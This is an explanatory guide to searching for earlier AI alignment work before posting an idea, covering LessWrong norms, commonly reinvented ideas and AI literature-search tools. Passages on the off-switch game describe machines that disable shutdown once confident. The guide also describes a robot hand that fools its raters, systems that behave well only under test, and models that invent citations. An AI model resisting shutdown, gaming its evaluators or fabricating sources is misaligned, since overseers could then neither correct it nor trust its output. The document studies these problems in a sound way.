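# Checking earlier alignment work before posting a new idea

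## What the advice says and why alignment ideas get rediscovered

AI alignment is research on making AI systems do what people want, including systems that may become more capable than the people who supervise them. Many newcomers already have an idea when they arrive. One first-time commenter on LessWrong, who was not a programmer, proposed giving several AI systems different goals and letting a plan go ahead only if it satisfied all of them. The commenter assumed others had already thought of this and asked why it wouldn't work.

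Other people had already written about a close relative of the proposal, called "debate", in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge. Earlier texts that contain an idea, or something close to it, are its prior work, and a person who arrives at the idea without knowing them has rediscovered or reinvented it. Researchers in the field often advise newcomers to look for prior work before they post.

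Earlier alignment work is spread across several places. Much of it appears as posts on LessWrong, a public discussion site. The Alignment Forum is a linked site that lets fewer people post. Academic researchers mostly put their papers on arXiv, a free server for papers that have often not yet been peer reviewed. AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also publish research on their own sites.

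### Shah's recommendation

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher then at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, stated the advice precisely in December 2019, when he wrote that thinking about a problem alone before reading what others have written about it is almost always wrong, including in alignment. He was answering a LessWrong user who had asked in which fields people should think first. The user had cited a researcher who liked to begin by staring at the problem and ignoring existing work. The user had also cited a field guide in which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, told readers to let their questions determine how often they went back to the papers.

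Shah recommends starting with a question. Shah had often heard newcomers say that they would learn linear algebra, probability theory, computational complexity, machine learning and deep reinforcement learning before working on AI safety. Shah thought this a mistake, because people can and should think about important questions before they have learned everything that might count as background. Shah suggested that published syllabuses and reading lists may encourage the habit, along with a general sense that only experts are allowed to do research. In *FAQ*, a page of career advice, Shah (2021) says that people who lead alignment research typically have a PhD in AI or a similar field, but that some got there without one.

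Once there is a question, which should be almost immediately, one of the first things to do is to find the existing research on it and read it. Other people have already done a lot of work, and a newcomer can take advantage of it. (Shah also thinks that working things out from first principles takes far too long to be worthwhile in most cases.)

Shah's advice is to start from a question and read only what bears on it. This is easy to confuse with "read everything first", the plan Shah was arguing against, which starts from a subject and has no obvious stopping point. Under Shah's advice, the commenter with the rival AI systems would read a handful of texts on debate and similar schemes and skip the course in probability theory.

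Shah limits the advice to people who would accept somewhat less understanding to get a much faster answer. Shah says people who want to understand a subject as well as they possibly can, however long it takes, should never look at the existing research and should derive all of it themselves. Most people with a proposal to post probably want the faster answer, since they want to know whether the proposal works.

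### The Alignment Newsletter

Shah also created the *Alignment Newsletter* (2018), which people can search for earlier work. The weekly email summarized new alignment papers and posts, usually with a short opinion on each. The first issue went out in April 2018 to Shah and one test recipient, and three years later the newsletter had 2,443 subscribers.

In *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective* (2019), Shah asked readers to think of the newsletter's spreadsheet as the real product and the weekly email as a log of changes to it. The spreadsheet contains everything from the newsletter plus a few other papers, sorted into categories, with summaries and opinions. Readers can use it to review a topic or to decide whether to read a new paper in full. Shah also recommended that anyone who comes across an interesting idea search the spreadsheet for related words to see what others have written.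 Shah expected this to help most with ideas from outside academia, and recommended Google Scholar for academic ones.

The spreadsheet was never complete. As of 2019 it had no content from before 2018, and it covered little of agent foundations, the mathematical study of what agents are and how they reason, because Shah found much of that work hard to understand. By 2021, Shah was choosing articles partly by how well they fitted Shah's own view of alignment. Shah warned in *Alignment Newsletter Three Year Retrospective* that this had made the newsletter a weaker overview of the field, and that other researchers would likely have picked quite a different set of articles.

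The larger problem now is that the spreadsheet is old. The last issue on Shah's list is number 173, whose audio version on the *Alignment Newsletter Podcast* is dated July 21, 2022. The newsletter has been on hiatus since. ChatGPT came out four months later, so the spreadsheet lacks nearly all the alignment research on the chatbots and agents that people use today. A match is still informative, but a search that finds nothing shows only that Shah and the other contributors had not summarized the idea, under those search terms, by mid-2022.

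### Why rediscovery is common

A newcomer who skips the search may simply be careless, but the field also makes searching hard. Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding AI alignment research*, tried to collect all of the field's literature in one dataset. This is what they had found by 2022:

| Where the text appeared | Items |
|---|---|
| Alignment Forum | 2,138 |
| Blogs and personal websites | 1,326 |
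| arXiv | 707 |
| Public wikis | 582 |
| Transcripts of talks and interviews | 494 |
| Summaries in Shah's newsletter | 420 |
| Reports and papers outside arXiv | 372 |
| Books | 23 |

These counts are out of date, but the pattern still matters for anyone searching. Only about 12% of these roughly 6,000 items were arXiv papers, so someone who searched papers alone would have missed most of the material. They would have missed theoretical work in particular, because it tended to appear on the Alignment Forum while applied work appeared on arXiv, and a newcomer's first idea is often theoretical. Kirchner and colleagues separately gathered more than 28,000 LessWrong posts, on all sorts of subjects, as a baseline for comparison. Searching can't find all prior work, because researchers also exchange ideas in instant messages and semi-public manuscripts.

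Even the people making the catalog, who had set out to find everything, evidently missed a lot. They noticed a suspicious drop in arXiv papers after 2019, so they trained a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, to recognize alignment papers. When they ran it on arXiv's main AI section, it picked out 4,621 more. Many of those may be false hits, since the classifier scored only 0.75 on a standard measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The field was also growing quickly, from fewer than 20 articles a year on the two main platforms in 2017 to more than 400 in 2022. Kirchner and colleagues conclude that researchers' preference for fast communication has left a scattered literature in which newcomers struggle to find their way.

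Unfamiliar vocabulary also makes earlier work hard to find. Suppose a newcomer worries that an AI system might come out of training with a different goal from the one its developers trained it on. Shah's newsletter covered this worry and close variants of it under "mesa optimization" in issue 58, "inner alignment" in issue 67 and "objective robustness" in issue 153. A newcomer who hadn't read some of the literature wouldn't know to search for these terms. The commenter who wrote about rival AI systems had the same difficulty, because they called the idea a "balance of powers" and the research on it was under "debate".

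Established researchers often don't build on each other's work either, which contributes to the problem. Nate Soares of MIRI argued in 2023 that alignment researchers don't "stack". If they did, a team four times as large would finish in about a quarter of the time. Instead, Soares saw each skilled new arrival strike out in a new direction. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, two of the field's early figures, gained nothing from each other's research programs, and John Wentworth's arrival did not speed up either of them much. Soares had tried several ways to get people to lead research in the same direction, without success.

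Soares was writing about speed, not rediscovery, and thought the pattern fairly healthy, since many sciences began with individuals pursuing their own directions. But when leading researchers each develop their own framework, nobody has much reason to translate between them, so the same idea can appear in two frameworks under different names.

One reader of the post blamed incentives. The reader argued that academic reviewers usually reject a paper that ignores available results, while a LessWrong author can have more fun and get more votes by reinventing a concept than by reviewing the literature. This is one person's impression, but it fits with LessWrong moderators' reports that new users sometimes argue against a position without linking to anyone who holds it.

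Another reader defended going separate ways. Soares had imagined that every approach takes 30 years, in which case adding people to new approaches saves no time. The reader instead treated the time as random, with an average of 30 years and an exponential distribution (the chance of finishing in the next year is the same however long the work has gone on). The first of *n* independent projects then finishes after 30/*n* years on average, the same as if *n* people had shared the work on one project, so on this model it does no harm that researchers don't stack.

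The calculation assumes that the *n* people are working on independent ideas, though. If two of them are unknowingly working on the same idea, they will probably run into the same dead ends, and the field in effect has *n* people working on *n* − 1 projects. Anyone who wants the field to pursue many separate directions therefore has a reason to check prior work, because otherwise nobody knows whether the directions are separate.

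### How LessWrong enforces the norm

LessWrong comes close to requiring new users to look for prior work. A member of the site's team reviews every new user's first post or comment before it is published. In 2023, after a surge of new users interested in AI, the team began rejecting more of these submissions. It announced in *[New] Rejected Content Section* that anyone could read the rejected ones, usually along with the reason for rejection.

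Two of the standard reasons concern prior work. The first is "Low Quality or 101-Level AI Content" ("101-level" means introductory). The moderators wrote that they look for good reasoning, a new and interesting point, new evidence, or a post that builds on earlier discussion, and they advise people who fall short to read more of the existing material. The second is "Not addressing relevant prior discussion", which covers posts that overlook arguments much of the audience already knows. The moderators suggest linking to existing posts, using the site's search and its page of concepts, or asking in the monthly open thread, a general discussion page where beginners' questions are welcome.

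Neither reason makes it wrong to rediscover an idea. Moderators can approve a post about an old idea if its author links to the earlier discussion and adds something, such as new evidence or a better argument. The moderators are concerned with their readers' time, whereas Shah's advice is about the researcher's own. A newcomer might therefore learn a great deal from reinventing an idea and still have nothing to post that LessWrong's regulars need to read.

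The moderators also tell new users not to be very afraid of submitting. The bar may be lower than new users think, and the worst outcome is now some feedback from the team rather than downvotes from many strangers. The moderators recommend keeping a first post short, so that nobody writes thousands of words only to hear about one serious flaw. They admit that their judgment is fallible and that they often disagree with each other, which is partly why they made the rejections public.

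Text written by AI has since become a major concern. In March 2026 the team set out new rules in *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*, where LLM stands for large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The moderators count as LLM output any text that a model wrote, human text that a model substantially revised, and model text that a human then edited. Authors must put all of it in labeled blocks that name the model. An automated detector now screens posts from established users as well as new ones, and rejects any that score above a threshold, which the team was lowering. The quality bar for newcomers hasn't changed, and a first post that consists largely of labeled blocks is unlikely to get through.

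The rules let authors use facts, arguments and examples that they found or developed with a model's help, provided that they write the words themselves. A newcomer can therefore have a chatbot search for prior work, but should not paste its summary of the results into the post. The moderators reason that readers take a post as testimony about what its author believes. An author who copies sentences from a model may be unable to explain, when asked, why a claim in them deserves so much confidence.

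The rules are not perfectly clear about which posts need a label. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, pointed out in the comments that they seemed to cover posts dictated and tidied up by a model. A moderator replied that lightly edited transcription needs no label.

A page of LessWrong's *Moderation Log* from mid-2025 shows some of what the team was rejecting even before these rules. Of the ten rejected posts, the moderators refused seven for relying on an LLM and one because they could not rule out that a model had written it. They marked the other two as difficult to evaluate. They cited missing prior discussion for none of the ten, though that is too few posts to give a rate. Several presented a grand new framework for AI or cognition, and prior work may well have been a problem there too, since a moderator who has already rejected a post as machine-written has no need to check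 it against the literature.

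## Which ideas are reinvented most often

Many newcomers rediscover the same few ideas. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who posts as johnswentworth, listed them in *Most People Start With The Same Few Bad Ideas* (2022). Wentworth was answering people who wanted to fund nearly everyone interested in alignment research, much as venture capitalists back many startups in the hope that a few succeed. That plan works best if the projects are independent, and Wentworth thought they wouldn't be, because most newcomers start with the same ideas.

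Wentworth guessed that about 75% of newcomers from machine learning first propose training an AI to help align AI. People who know less about the standard arguments tend to suggest training an AI on human feedback or fixing problems until they go away. People with a theoretical bent or a background in older kinds of AI tend to reinvent ways for a machine to infer what people want.

Wentworth also guessed that most newcomers take about five years to get from their first idea to plausibly useful work. Both figures are personal impressions. Wentworth called the whole post highly subjective and tentative, and said the five-year figure came from very limited data. Wentworth also estimated that one summer training program shortened that time by about three years for the typical participant, but had trained only about a dozen people in it, and nobody could yet know where they would be three years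 later.

### AI that helps align AI

The first idea, as a newcomer might put it, is that people won't be able to check the work of a very capable AI, so another AI should do it. The second AI might interpret the first one's internals, point out problems in its plans, or design a safer system. The LessWrong commenter who wanted rival AI systems to approve each other's plans proposed a version of this.

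The best-known early proposal for having AI systems check each other is debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. Two systems argue over a question and a human judges who is right. The hope is that judging the arguments is easier than finding the answer, since each system gains by exposing the other's errors.

The standard difficulty is whether people can trust the helper. If it is capable enough to catch everything the other system might do, people need a reason to believe it is aligned, which is the problem they started with. A weaker helper that is easier to trust may miss things. The two systems may also share faults, especially if one company trained both in the same way.

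Wentworth's post lists the idea as a common one but doesn't explain what is wrong with it. One reader asked whether the problem was that the helper might be misaligned or that it would need a complete model of human values. Another pointed to a separate series of posts by Wentworth, but warned that it was rough and didn't cover many of the ideas comprehensively.

AI companies now often use models to help train, explain and check other models. In 2022 Anthropic trained a model partly on a model's judgments about which answers better followed a written list of principles. OpenAI used GPT-4 in 2023 to write explanations of neurons in an older model, GPT-2, and in 2024 trained a model to find mistakes in code written by ChatGPT. As of 2026, the leading companies routinely use models to test and monitor other models, but they still have to decide how far to trust the model that does the checking.

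### Human feedback and fixing problems as they appear

The second idea is to have people rate what an AI does and train it to get good ratings. Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind showed in 2017 that this could work for tasks that are hard to specify. People watched pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and chose the one that looked more like a backflip, and the robot learned to do a backflip after about 900 of these choices.

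The same project also produced an example of the standard difficulty. A simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The training had rewarded what looked good to the raters. With a more capable system, the raters may not be able to tell whether it has done the task or only appears to have done it.

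Fixing problems as they appear has a similar weakness, because it only works if people notice the problem and its first occurrence isn't a disaster. If a system behaves well whenever people test it, testing won't reveal the problems they need to fix.

OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained with human feedback, less than three months after Wentworth's post. Companies still train their chatbots this way, though they now add feedback from other models and automatic tests. They also find and fix many problems after release. Both ideas are now close to existing practice, so a newcomer who proposes either one would need to say what they would do differently about errors that raters can't see.

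### Inferring what people want

The third idea is that, because nobody can write down everything people care about, a machine should watch people and work out what they want. This is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), for which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published early algorithms in 2000. One difficulty is that people make mistakes. A machine that watches someone lose at chess might infer that they wanted to lose, unless it starts with some assumptions about how people make mistakes.

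Russell and three colleagues introduced cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) in 2016. In CIRL, a machine tries to help a person, but only the person knows what they want, so the machine has a reason to watch, ask and accept correction. Wentworth's own first idea was a variant of CIRL, written in notes from about 2016 or 2017 that became a post in 2020.

In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), the same four researchers then used CIRL to study whether a machine would let a person switch it off. A machine with a fixed goal usually has a reason to disable its off switch, since it can't achieve the goal once it is off. In the game, the machine can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide.

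Suppose the machine thinks that an action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4.

- Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Deferring to a person who never errs is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the person allows the action if it is good and stops it if it is bad.

So the machine does best by deferring. But if the person makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, a good action goes ahead with probability 1 − *e*, contributing 6(1 − *e*), and a bad one goes ahead with probability *e*, contributing −4*e*. Deferring is then worth 6 − 10*e*, which is better than acting only if *e* is below 0.4. If the person decides by tossing a coin, deferring is worth only 1, so the machine should ignore them.

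Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a more realistic model of error, in which people err less often when more is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solves the game for any beliefs and any pattern of errors, and finds that the machine's choice depends on just five statistics.

The best-known objection is that the machine stops deferring once it is sure of the goal. In the example, let *p* be the machine's probability that the action is good. Acting is worth 20*p* − 10 and deferring is worth 10*p* − 10*e*. When *p* is at least one half, deferring is better only if *e* is less than 1 − *p*. So the machine defers only while it thinks the person is less likely than it is to be wrong.

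| Machine's probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring if the person never errs | Deferring wins if the error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | Never wins |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved a general version of the last row: if a machine is certain of the person's preferences, deferring is optimal only if the person is perfectly rational. They also noted that their model is limited because the person's decision is the machine's only source of information about the goal. A machine with other sources might disable its switch, learn what it could from them, and then decide for itself. Arbital, a wiki that covered alignment, has a page on this difficulty, which it calls the "problem of fully updated deference".

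A machine is sometimes right not to defer to a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off. The danger is that the machine may be confident but wrong, and in 2018 Ryan Carey gave examples in which an error in its model of what people value removes its reason to obey a shutdown command. Designers can't fix this just by making the machine more uncertain, because Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a machine with more uncertainty than the evidence warrants is less useful, and that the loss grows when it has more actions to choose from.

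Researchers still work on the model. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) extends it to players who can't see everything, and cites both Carey and the Arbital page. Like IRL, training on human feedback infers a goal from people's choices, though CIRL itself has not become the usual way to train chatbots. Anyone who comes up with a CIRL variant today should be ready to explain what their machine does once it becomes confident.

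### Whether these are bad ideas

Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, objected to the word "bad" in a comment on Wentworth's post. Hubinger thought the various ways of using AI to align AI were all reasonable directions, although nobody knew how to make any of them work. He saw the problem as their being "entire research topics unto themselves" and not yet ideas for solving alignment. Another commenter had learned from conversations at a conference that their own proposals had the same problem.

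On this view, "train an AI to find flaws in another AI's plans" is a topic. It becomes an idea when someone says which flaws the AI should find, how to train it to find them, and how people would know if it missed one. Prior work shows which of these questions already have answers.

Other commenters worried that researchers dismiss ideas too early. One warned, in the most popular comment, that people might reject every idea because none is guaranteed to work, and end up with a collection of underdeveloped ideas that each had one known flaw. Wentworth replied that an objection like "this fails in case X" often points to a much broader class of failures. Newcomers tend to argue that X is unlikely, when they should ask what else would go wrong for the same reason. Wentworth argued that AI will bring surprises, so a plan that can't survive any surprise will fail.

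Quintin Pope disagreed, and thought that the alignment community often dismissed ideas for the wrong reasons and that reasoning correctly without experiments is very hard. For instance, Pope called rewarding an AI for making people smile a terrible idea that would probably fail, but said nobody had given a clear mechanistic reason why it must. Wentworth answered that nobody could prove such things in such a young field. Wentworth thought most people should ignore ideas that look unlikely to work, while one or two people keep looking at them in case the others are wrong.

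Radford Neal argued that the standard objection to an idea might be wrong, and that newcomers who get used to hearing it from a mentor may never notice. Neal thought a dismissal was easier to question in a paper than when it came from a mentor in conversation. Wentworth agreed that newcomers shouldn't defer to a mentor, and preferred that they look for holes in their own plans with a group of peers.

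Companies have since assigned far more than one or two people to the first two families of ideas. This counts against calling either topic a "bad idea", but it doesn't show that anyone has overcome the objections. A company can use human feedback because it makes a chatbot more helpful today, even if the method would fail on a system that can fool its raters. Wentworth's label better fits a newcomer's first version, which usually presents the topic as a solution and doesn't mention the standard difficulty. David Manheim made a similar point about funding in the comments, saying that someone interested only in an idea on the list won't get a grant for it without a really great argument.

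### Rediscoveries by established researchers

Experienced researchers also rediscover ideas. Stephen Casper, an interpretability researcher, argued in 2023 that the AI safety community had renamed an existing problem. Many neurons in a neural network respond to several unrelated things, and in 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues called such neurons "polysemantic". Researchers at Anthropic later studied "superposition", in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting the features overlap. Machine learning researchers had studied what Casper considers the same problem since at least 2012, under the name "entanglement", and had developed many methods for disentangling features. Sanjeev Arora and colleagues had also used "superposition" in 2016, to describe how a language model's representation of a word combines its several meanings.

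The later work did help explain when and why a network lets features overlap, whereas disentanglement research had mostly tried to build networks that keep them apart. In 2022 the Anthropic researchers trained tiny networks on features they had chosen themselves, and found that the networks packed in more features when each one appeared only rarely. Casper has a stronger case that one of the remedies was a reinvention. Anthropic proposed making neurons in the same layer compete, and AlexNet, an image-recognition network, had used a form of such competition in 2012.

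Logical induction resembles earlier work even more closely. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) wanted a way to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical claims that nobody has proved or refuted, such as one about a distant digit of pi. They treat each probability as the price of a share that pays $1 if the claim is true. The prices are good enough if no efficient trading strategy with limited risk can make unlimited profits from them.

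Eleven years earlier, in *Defensive Forecasting*, Vovk, Takemura and Shafer had studied a game in which a forecaster announces a probability and a skeptic bets against it. They proved that the forecaster can always keep the skeptic from making money if the skeptic's bets are continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast changes the bet only slightly. The proof is short. Suppose the skeptic would bet on the event at any price below 70 cents and against it at any price above. The forecaster announces 70%, and the skeptic doesn't bet. If the skeptic would bet on the event at every price, the forecaster announces 100%, so the bet can't win anything. If the skeptic would always bet against it, the forecaster announces 0%.

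Garrabrant and colleagues use the same central step, combining many traders into one and finding prices at which the combined trader has no reason to trade. They also require continuous strategies, for a similar reason. Their problem case is a sentence that is true exactly if its own price is below 50 cents. If traders could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, no stable price would exist. Vovk and colleagues had discussed an event that happens exactly when its forecast is below 50%, and shown that their forecasts approach 50%.

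Garrabrant and colleagues wrote a long related work section that credits earlier work on betting arguments and prediction markets, but their reference list contains nothing by Shafer or Vovk. They also made a large contribution of their own. In the earlier game, the forecaster learns each outcome before the next round, while a mathematical claim may stay unresolved for a very long time. Their algorithm handles every sentence of a formal language at once, including sentences about its own probabilities, and they prove that it learns to trust its future beliefs.

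The earlier idea was itself partly a rediscovery. According to *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* (2007), Levin had essentially introduced the method before two other groups, one including Takemura, rediscovered it. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (2025) traces the broader view of prediction as a game back to Abraham Wald in 1945. Even a careful search can miss such work, particularly when it lies in another field. For example, *How to base probability theory on perfect-information games* (Shafer, Vovk and Chychyla, 2009) presents its approach as an alternative foundation for probability theory, which is not an obvious place to look for help with unproved mathematics.

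The third case involves two research communities. Researchers in natural language processing had been studying the internals of language models since about 2016, and had held a popular workshop on the subject since 2018. Olah introduced the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020, for work on image models. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) write in *Mechanistic?* that the approach was new for image models, where most researchers were highlighting the pixels that mattered to a model's decision. But when the mechanistic interpretability community moved on to language models in 2021, its goals and methods continued what the language researchers were already doing.

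The language researchers complained publicly. One joked that it was the time of year to reinvent probing (training a simple program to read information out of a model's internal states). Another criticized a prominent paper for ignoring about five years of directly relevant work. In a popular guide, Neel Nanda attributed activation patching, a way of testing what part of a network does by replacing its internal values, to a 2022 paper, but Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that two other groups had applied it to neural networks in 2020. Saphra and Wiegreffe don't put all the blame on the newcomers, since until mid-2023 the new community mostly shared its results on forums and chat servers and at invitation-only workshops, and many language researchers didn't know it existed.

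Saphra and Wiegreffe also credit the new community with advances. Earlier researchers had described individual attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between words. The newcomers explained how pairs of heads together continue a repeated pattern, such as predicting B after ABABA. They more often confirmed their explanations by intervening on the model, and they brought money and many new people into the field.

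By not reading earlier work, the newcomers mainly missed a set of known mistakes. By 2018 language researchers had found that badly designed probes could seem to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones, and they had developed better controls. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that many of the old criticisms also apply to newer methods, and that researchers have had to argue again for testing them by intervention. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that a group of researchers fears similar repetition in research on scheming, in which an AI system secretly works against the people in charge of it. They fear this work is repeating errors made 50 years ago by scientists who wanted to show that apes could learn language.

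## How to search before posting, and what to do with the result

Someone with an idea to post can check it for prior work in eight steps, and can often stop before the last.

1. Write the idea in one sentence, without any invented terms.
2. List the names that academics and forum users might give it.
3. Search LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, including LessWrong's concept pages, which explain a topic briefly and link to posts about it.
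4. Look for the idea in recent surveys of the field.
5. Search arXiv and Google Scholar.
6. Take the best result, read the older works it cites, and look for newer works that cite it. Google Scholar lists the newer ones under "Cited by".
7. Ask an AI research tool, and open every source it names.
8. Ask in LessWrong's open thread.

It helps to read surveys before individual papers, because survey writers have often already worked out which names refer to the same idea. For example, one annual review of alignment research searched arXiv for the word "alignment" and noted that some academics say "steerability" instead. Its 2025 edition has about 800 links, up from about 300 the year before.

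The last step can work even if nobody remembers the source. One Alignment Forum commenter replied to a shutdown proposal that someone had probably made it before, but wasn't sure who was first. The commenter still named the main obstacle, which was that a switch for one machine doesn't affect any other machines it has built.

### A worked search

Suppose a newcomer thinks that an AI unsure of its goal will let people switch it off, and calls this the "Epistemic Humility Protocol". Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published the idea in 2016 as the off-switch game. In December 2026, searches found their paper only with some wordings.

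| Query | Result |
|---|---|
| "Epistemic Humility Protocol for safe superintelligence", on arXiv | Seven papers, none of them the off-switch paper |
| "humble AI doubt-based kill switch acceptance" | Two papers, one of which cites the off-switch paper |
| "an AI unsure of its goal will let itself be switched off", on arXiv | The off-switch paper, in first place |
| The same sentence, on the web | The off-switch paper, in third place |
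| The same sentence, on Wikipedia | Only general articles, such as "Instrumental convergence" |

Searching for the invented name failed partly because it was already in use. *Box Maze* (2026) describes an "Epistemic Humility Protocol" that makes a language model mark what it doesn't know. A web search with similar wording found an MIT News article about "humble" AI for medical diagnosis. A newcomer who stopped there might have concluded that the idea was new.

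Searching for the plain sentence also led to the main objection. The first web result was the comments page of a blog post, *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). "Assistance games" is another name for CIRL, and "fully-updated deference" is Arbital's name for the objection. The newcomer can search for the second name to find the original statement of the objection and some disagreement about it. One person on the Alignment Forum thought it plausible that the problem wouldn't be big, but doubted that uncertainty about the goal solved the most important problems anyway.

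A survey provides the academic terms for an idea. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) covers the idea in one paragraph under "corrigibility", the usual term for an AI's willingness to accept correction or shutdown. It gives the conditions for the result and cites papers on both sides of a debate about it. A newer paper, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), adds the terms "interruptibility" and "shutdownable".

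With the new vocabulary, the newcomer can search arXiv for "corrigibility from uncertainty about the reward function, and when it fails". The first result was *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), the paper with Ryan Carey's examples of disobedient machines. It cites a 2015 paper by Soares and colleagues that set out what a corrigible system should do. For instance, the system should have no incentive to press its own shutdown button or to stop people from pressing it.

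Searching forwards for papers that mention the off-switch game turns up *The Veto Variable* (2026), which summarizes when the original result fails. It also turns up Nayebi's more ambitious *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*. That paper gives the machine five separate objectives in strict order of priority, including deferring to people, keeping the switch available and telling the truth, and proves that the resulting machine is corrigible in a version of the game. A newcomer who has searched this far knows that the idea is ten years old, what the main objections are, and what researchers have tried since.

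These rankings will vary between search engines and over time. An engine that matches exact words may return nothing for a whole sentence. It then works better to enter two or three of the main words, and after that to try the other names.

### What AI tools find and miss

AI tools can help find earlier work that uses unfamiliar vocabulary, because a user can describe an idea without knowing what others call it. Mathematicians usually look for earlier results by following long chains of references or guessing the right search phrase. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), by OpenAI and several mathematicians, reports that they could instead give GPT-5 the statement itself.

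The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists over 1,000 problems posed by Paul Erdős. He marks a problem as open if he doesn't know of a paper that solves it. According to Scientific American, ChatGPT found published solutions to ten of these "open" problems and partial solutions to 11. An OpenAI vice president announced that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved problems, but Smithsonian Magazine reports that it had only located existing solutions, which is what someone checking for prior work needs it to do.

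*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger test at Google DeepMind. In December 2025, researchers gave an AI agent all 700 problems then marked as open. An automatic check and several rounds of human review left 13 answers that were correct and addressed the problem Erdős had intended. Eight of those 13 problems already had published solutions. The agent had found five of these solutions in the literature and worked out the other three answers itself. People found the earlier solutions to those three problems afterwards.

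The longest and hardest part of the project was checking whether the solutions were already in the literature and whether they answered the intended question. The number of apparently new solutions fell from nine to five during the checking. An offhand remark in a 1981 paper had already settled one problem, though its authors seemed not to have noticed. Feng and colleagues also warn of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces something from its training data without crediting it.

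On Christmas morning in 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted an AI-generated proof for Erdős problem 333 and said that, to the best of his knowledge, it was the first Erdős problem a model had solved entirely by itself. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had resolved the problem in a 1977 paper. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) quotes Barreto asking everyone to put more effort into literature search, as "someone who has fallen for this twice now".

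A newcomer usually has a vaguer question than a mathematician with a precise statement. In *Inspire*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on something closer to the newcomer's question. They took 476 computer science papers and described the problem behind each one, leaving out the solution. The agents could search only literature from at least three months before the paper came out, and each could submit up to ten results. Ding and colleagues then checked how many of the works the paper had built on were among those results.

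The best of the six models, Claude Opus 5, found at least one of these works for 72% of the problems, but only 22% of the works overall. For 17% of the problems, its searches never found a relevant work. For another 10%, they found one but the model left it out of its answer. Gemini 3.5 Flash did worse despite using about 35 searches and page visits per problem, compared with 21 for Claude Opus 5. *TaxoBench* (2026) found similar gaps between AI agents and experts who had written surveys. The best agent found 21% of the papers the experts had cited, and newer agents reached 25%. An AI tool's list is therefore a good place to start following citations, but it isn't good evidence that no other relevant work exists.

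Models can also invent sources, particularly when they answer from memory. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (Topaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by removing a reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asking models without web access to supply it. Of 24,518 answers, 55% named a paper that didn't appear to exist. The figure was 35% for the five models released in 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, 10%, but it declined to answer about half the time. Even when a model named a real paper and gave a working identifier, the list of authors was right only about half the time.

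Recent papers seem to be the riskiest. In *GhostCite* (2026), 28% of the citations dated 2000 were invented, compared with 99% of those dated 2025. Some invented citations get past reviewers. Denny, Hua and Barbre (2026), in *Testing Our Foundations*, found 17 in the 2026 proceedings of one computing education conference, up from three the year before. According to *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (2026), the detection company GPTZero found more than 100 in papers published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Opening each source catches these errors and is the only way to learn whether a real paper contains the idea.

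Asking a model whether an idea is new is also risky. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2025), 13 experts looked for the origins of 50 AI-written research proposals and papers. They judged that 24% had copied or borrowed heavily from earlier work, whose authors agreed. The figure was 36% including cases where Gupta and Pruthi couldn't reach the original authors. The closest copies had all passed an automated check for similar papers. One proposal matched a published method step by step, but called a "weighted adjacency matrix" a "resonance graph".

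Gupta and Pruthi then had GPT-4o disguise the ideas in 480 existing papers. When given both a disguised copy and its original, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognized about 89% of the copies. When they had to find the original with a search tool, they caught 69% and 51%. Newer models search better, but the result suggests asking a tool for the closest earlier work and then comparing the two ideas oneself.

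In 2026, a former quantitative trader who was new to AI safety built a database to make the whole field easier to search. The trader started with about 350 papers from Claude and some existing lists, then collected about 8,000 papers that cited at least three of these. Claude read, summarized and tagged the roughly 3,000 that it was confident were about AI safety. The database has close to 4,000 papers from 2020 onwards, and its creator has found it useful for tracking down datasets and all the papers on a given technique.

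Because the project followed citations between papers, it missed most blog posts and other work outside arXiv. Readers soon pointed out that it lacked many good LessWrong posts, two papers from Anthropic's interpretability site, and everything from *Distill*, an online journal that published early interpretability research. The creator started working on a way to add forum posts. In the worked search, the database would have missed the off-switch paper, which is too old, and probably the forum discussion of fully updated deference. The database may be more useful for checking an idea about recent experiments.

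### How long to search

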